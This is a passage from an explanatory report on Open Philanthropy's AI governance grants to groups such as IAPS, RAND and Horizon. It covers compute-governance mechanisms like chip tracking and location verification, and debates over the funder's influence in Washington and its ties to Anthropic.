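IAPS grew out of an AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Muehlhauser investigated a $612,185 contract for governance research there, which Open Philanthropy hoped would inform its grantmaking strategy.

The team became IAPS in 2023. It works on AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance. Open Philanthropy first gave the new institute $2.9 million for salaries, running costs and researcher development, then added $828,049 in April 2024. A year later, Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* provided $11.5 million, or nearly $5.8 million a year.

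IAPS's other funders gave much less. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry on a site that compiles grant records, lists $572,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including matching money, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. The program's grant provided about ten times as much per year. If the program withdrew, IAPS would probably have to shrink considerably.

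### RAND and the other recipients

After Matheny became president of RAND, the large US policy research organisation, in 2022, the program funded work there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a $5.5 million grant, recommended by Muehlhauser, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used it for a technology policy training program and a research fund. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, another $10.5 million six months later also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

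Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. In September 2025, it gave $10 million over three years for Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. RAND's *Canary* describes the project as a joint effort with the nonprofit evaluator METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, ideally before release. The program has also supported RAND's Meselson Center, which wrote a report on how companies can protect their trained models from theft.

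Muehlhauser investigated a $24,350 Open Philanthropy grant to CNAS, a Washington think tank, to explore possible governance projects. Good Ventures lists $8.3 million for CNAS over three years.

The earliest large grant in the table went to UCLA's law school, where two professors planned to hire two fellows for three years of academic research. Helen Toner investigated the grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, and later joined CSET's founding team. Open Philanthropy more recently recommended a grant of about $5.4 million over four years to create a technical AI governance program at the University of Oxford.

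Grants for international work were smaller. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works with the United Nations, and about $1.2 million to the Safe AI Forum, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. It also paid the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 for papers, roundtables and policy briefings. The three organizations received about $3.3 million in total, less than a tenth of CSET's 2021 renewal. This difference fits Muehlhauser's preference for starting with US policy.

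### Why chips can be counted and controlled

A frontier model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but computing power requires chips, which someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, several of them from GovAI, gave four reasons for governing AI through chips: large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell, regulators can measure how much computing power someone has, and very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

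California's law sets a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time. Those chips would draw tens of megawatts of power. A government could plausibly find out about that many chips, but it could never find every copy of an algorithm.

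Few of the published grants are only for compute governance. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $50,532 for a workshop of compute experts, including chip designers. It also gave the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung about $444,000, partly for reports on the microchip supply chain. These grants and two others, described below, total under $900,000. IAPS, GovAI and CSET probably spent much more of Open Philanthropy's money on compute governance through general support grants, but the database doesn't show how much.

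### Chip tracking

Under a full tracking scheme, manufacturers would report who bought each advanced chip, and owners would report resales. A regulator could then notice an undeclared cluster or a shipment that went missing after leaving the factory. CSET's supply chain research helps by identifying the few companies whose records would cover most of the market.

Smugglers can defeat such a scheme with shell companies and false paperwork in third countries. A developer can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad without moving any chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* acknowledges that even the existing export controls have gaps in enforcement. The program granted the institute $240,597 to find out why compliance fails and to design an enforcement program involving several agencies.

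The US restricts exports of advanced chips but keeps no general register of who owns them. It has also loosened some of these controls. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than the models previously allowed, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### Licences for large clusters

A licence would require the owner of a cluster above a certain size to get permission to operate it, presumably on conditions such as security checks. The federal government does not license clusters, and the closest the US has come is the reporting rule in Biden's revoked executive order, which applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

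Any fixed threshold gets less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. The job that took 29,000 chips would take about 9,700 a year later and 3,200 the year after that. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to license more and more ordinary businesses. Developers could also split a training run across several clusters, each just under the limit.

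The program has paid for much of GovAI's and IAPS's work on compute governance. That work has not led to a licence, so the program can't yet claim a policy success here.

### Security features on the chip

A chip can also help enforce rules about its own use. Longview Philanthropy, another AI safety funder, cites two commercial precedents in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. Apple uses hardware to help keep unapproved apps off iPhones, and Nvidia limited how well some of its graphics chips could mine cryptocurrency so that gamers could buy them.

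The most developed proposal is location verification, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of IAPS examined in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

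The method depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could use it in a different device near the server, which would respond in place of a chip in another country. Nvidia's mining limit is a discouraging precedent, because miners got around it in little more than a year, and a government that wanted AI chips would have more money and more reason to try. New features also don't affect most chips already sold.

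Some buyers would object to any such feature. The design partly answers Tyler Cowen's complaint about surveillance, since an export check needs to reveal only the country a chip is in. Longview Philanthropy prioritizes research that keeps the precise location private. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* supports more ambitious designs that could verify international agreements on AI without exposing private information. Foreign customers may not trust those assurances. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in one of its chips, and the company denied that they existed.

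Open Philanthropy entered this area early with a small grant of $154,801 to Rethink Priorities for research focused on hardware security features. Aarne later wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) with two researchers at CNAS. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for exports of advanced chips, and that July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring it. Both came after the IAPS and CNAS reports, so the reports may plausibly have had some influence, but officials could have reached the same idea because they were worried about smuggling.

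## How do the policy fellowships work, and does the funder have too much influence?

In 2021 Open Philanthropy started and funded a fellowship that placed specialists in AI and biological risks in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, now runs it. Critics say such funding gives a few billionaires too much power over AI policy. Reporters have documented that people and groups funded by Open Philanthropy have a lot of access to policymakers, and that one of those groups, RAND, helped draft a presidential order. Their reporting does not show Open Philanthropy telling a fellow or a think tank what to write, but some of the conflicts of interest are real.

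### The first fellows

When Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship to effective altruists, it said it wanted more people working where US policy overlapped with its "longtermism-motivated work". Most positions called for several years' experience and expertise in AI or biosecurity, but recent graduates could become junior fellows at think tanks. Applicants didn't need a background in policy.

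Successful applicants first learned how Washington works. According to Open Philanthropy, those heading for agencies and think tanks trained remotely for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, then spent a weekend in Washington. Those heading for Congress trained there full-time for three weeks. Everyone then had to find a host or leave, with staff providing introductions and interview coaching. Few were likely to fail, because offices were keen to have specialists they didn't have to pay. TechCongress, a similar fellowship, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. Open Philanthropy's placements lasted six months for junior fellows and a year for the rest, with the possibility of a second term.

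The first class of fifteen fellows started work in summer 2022. Open Philanthropy's published biographies show ten at think tanks, three in agencies and two in Congress. Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. An astrophysicist from Nvidia joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and a researcher on algorithmic fairness went to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Open Philanthropy says the class cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow including administrative costs. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation.

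### Horizon takes over

The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET. While recruiting there, he met people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had no nonprofit of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project while he ran it independently. After one round, he turned it into Horizon.

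The basic design has changed little. For the 2027 class, applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The host directs and supervises the work. Horizon pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, fellows $130,000 and a new grade of senior fellows at least $190,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want low pay to put people off, but that very high pay would attract people who would never stay on a government salary.

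Horizon has more than 100 fellows and alumni, and over 90% of the alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and the Department of War. One early fellow helped the health department run its free Covid test and mask scheme. The 90% figure doesn't show how many would have ended up in such jobs without the fellowship, which attracts people who already want them. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge wrote in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. But the fellows it interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

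### Who pays, and what the rules prevent

US law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government, so a fellow can draft legislation for a senator while Horizon pays the fellow's salary. Horizon's main safeguard is to refuse money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. It also takes no policy positions and says it leaves decisions about the fellows' work entirely to their hosts.

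These rules don't stop fellows from working on subjects a donor has an interest in. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks congressional fellows should have to avoid such subjects. That would rule out much of the job for an AI fellow funded by Open Philanthropy.

Good Ventures provided about 99% of Horizon's listed gifts for 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures that year and $140,000 from everyone else, though it may omit some gifts from individuals. For 2022 it lists about $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many donors and pays some of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so it is unclear whose money that was. Horizon spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the Good Ventures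 money could have covered more than four years at that rate. A reserve of that size gives Horizon some freedom to disagree with its main donor while the money lasts.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

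Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide who was behind the fellows.

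Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that even in the first round the organisation "did not play an active role" in choosing, training or placing fellows. Several of the congressional offices said senior staff supervised the fellows or the senator made the decisions. The office of Todd Young, one of Schumer's three, said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy.

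The fellowship favoured people who cared about Open Philanthropy's subjects, which is different from requiring them to agree with its conclusions. Politico found an August 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The 2021 call had also asked for people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Open Philanthropy kept some formal control in the first round, because fellows needed its agreement to get a second term.

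The charge of secrecy is weaker. Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's story as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". By then Open Philanthropy had published the cost of the first class and the names, backgrounds and hosts of all its fellows. But Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

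Politico showed that the fellows had access, and it's reasonable to assume that some of them influenced bills, since drafting legislation was part of the job description. Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written for Open Philanthropy's benefit. Stretton's objection doesn't depend on one, because a fellow who already shares a donor's priorities needs no instructions, and a senator's other staff may not know enough about AI to notice what the fellow's advice leaves out.

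### RAND and Biden's AI order

The evidence of influence on a text is stronger for RAND. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. In April of that year Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the plan was not final.

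That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. They were particularly involved in section 4, which deals with safety standards and requires developers to report on powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarised the reporting in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress weeks before.

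RAND described its part as making initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That can be true if his staff did the drafting. RAND also said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

RAND clearly helped shape the order, but the order required reports rather than the licences Alstott had wanted. Officials often ask think tanks for drafts, and the White House was free to reject these. Open Philanthropy's part was to give a large sum to someone whose views it knew well. It could expect him to treat AI catastrophe as a serious problem without asking him to. Readers of the order couldn't tell who had paid for the expertise behind it.

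### Attacks from the right

The critics in Politico's 2023 story mostly wanted more attention to the harms AI already causes. Later attacks came largely from conservatives who thought the network wanted too much regulation. In 2024 Cruz asked four agencies for records about AI staff on outside salaries, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He pointed out that agencies don't have to report these arrangements to the government's personnel office, which is a good argument for a public register. Much of the rest was inaccurate. The headline attributed the funding to "Big Tech", although the fellows' money came from Moskovitz's philanthropy. In his letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company owns or funds it.

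Late that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the British institute GovAI, should have registered as foreign agents before trying to influence US policy, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discussed export controls on chips. One Horizon fellow had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill, so the fellow's involvement is only a possibility.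 By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe the fellowship as a Democratic project.

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 with government records. Its *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so in this case taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often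 support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors were dictating his views.

### Ties to Anthropic

In 2023 Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors while also leading grants to groups that proposed rules for companies like it. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company, and Muehlhauser said the seat was unpaid and came without shares. But directors owe a duty to their company whether or not they own shares in it, so the two roles could still conflict. He has since left the board.

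People at Open Philanthropy and RAND also had personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the company's chief executive. Matheny became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic in September 2023. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial stake.

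Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer gains personally if Anthropic prospers, but his charity has more to give away. Coefficient Giving recommended over $900 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, so the stake would pay for a little more than half a year of grants at that rate.

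The program's policies have not always matched Anthropic's positions. Muehlhauser proposed licences for frontier models in April 2023, and two months later Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The program's grantees and Anthropic have agreed on chip exports. But CSET argued for controls on chipmaking equipment before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests can't have been the original reason for its position.

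Critics also say that strict rules help the biggest companies, whatever those companies say in public. Levine argued that rules for frontier models instead burden companies with vast resources and leave start-ups and independent researchers alone. He is right about firms that stay below the threshold, but a firm trying to catch up with Anthropic would eventually cross it and face the same costs with less money.

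### Too little advocacy?

Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that funders were paying for too much research and too little advocacy. The program's published grants partly support his argument, since most of the large ones went to think tanks and universities, and a report on how to track chips achieves little if nobody persuades Congress to read it.

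Open Philanthropy was cautious partly because, in 2020, its staff did not yet know which laws to ask for. It also wanted support from both parties, which a loud campaign can put at risk. In addition, US tax law penalises private foundations such as Good Ventures for spending on lobbying, so research and training are easier to fund. By 2023 the first reason was weaker, because Muehlhauser had his list of twelve policies.

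The organisation has since moved closer to the critics' position. In October 2025 it was looking for one or two policy advisers to work on "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy", according to Coefficient Giving's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*. Advisers who made grants would each direct $10 million to $30 million in their first year, a large addition to a team of eleven. A few months later it sought a communications grantmaker to fund polling, training for spokespeople, and social media and advertising campaigns. Watney's appointment in July 2026 further increased its focus on Washington.

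The policy goals remained modest. The advisers were to start with transparency about frontier models, security standards, tests for national security risks, and government's capacity to deal with those risks. The list did not include licences, and the organisation did not expect the advisers to have to register as lobbyists. Someone who thinks the danger calls for much stronger laws could reasonably still find this too cautious. But more open advocacy would answer part of Skaggs's complaint, because lawmakers can judge a campaign that names its funder more easily than advice from their own staff.

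### Many groups, one funder

CSET, IAPS and Horizon have all relied heavily on Moskovitz's money. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Berger and Oehlsen say their organisation, Open Philanthropy, deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with each other. Their main example is a pair of studies on AI and biological weapons, by two groups it had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so both could be right, but they support opposing views of the risk. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute that strongly challenged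 the funder's views.

The example is good evidence that a grantee can publish an unwelcome result. RAND kept its funding afterwards, as the 2025 grant for Canary shows. But both studies rest on the premise that AI-assisted bioweapons are an important subject. Raji and Venkatasubramanian objected to the choice of subject, and the organisation does not claim to be neutral about that, since it openly concentrates on the worst risks. Some fellows have worked on other problems, such as auditing AI tools for equity, though the hosts and fellows chose those topics themselves.

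RAND is also a poor guide to what a smaller group would dare to publish, because it is large and has many other sources of income. IAPS depends on the program, so its staff have more reason to avoid offending the funder. If they decided not to write a report for that reason, outsiders would never know.

More large donors would make AI safety groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving. TNW reported in 2026 that large donations to AI safety were on hold until AI companies went public, after which Anthropic's employees could give away large sums. But groups that took this money might find it harder to criticise Anthropic.
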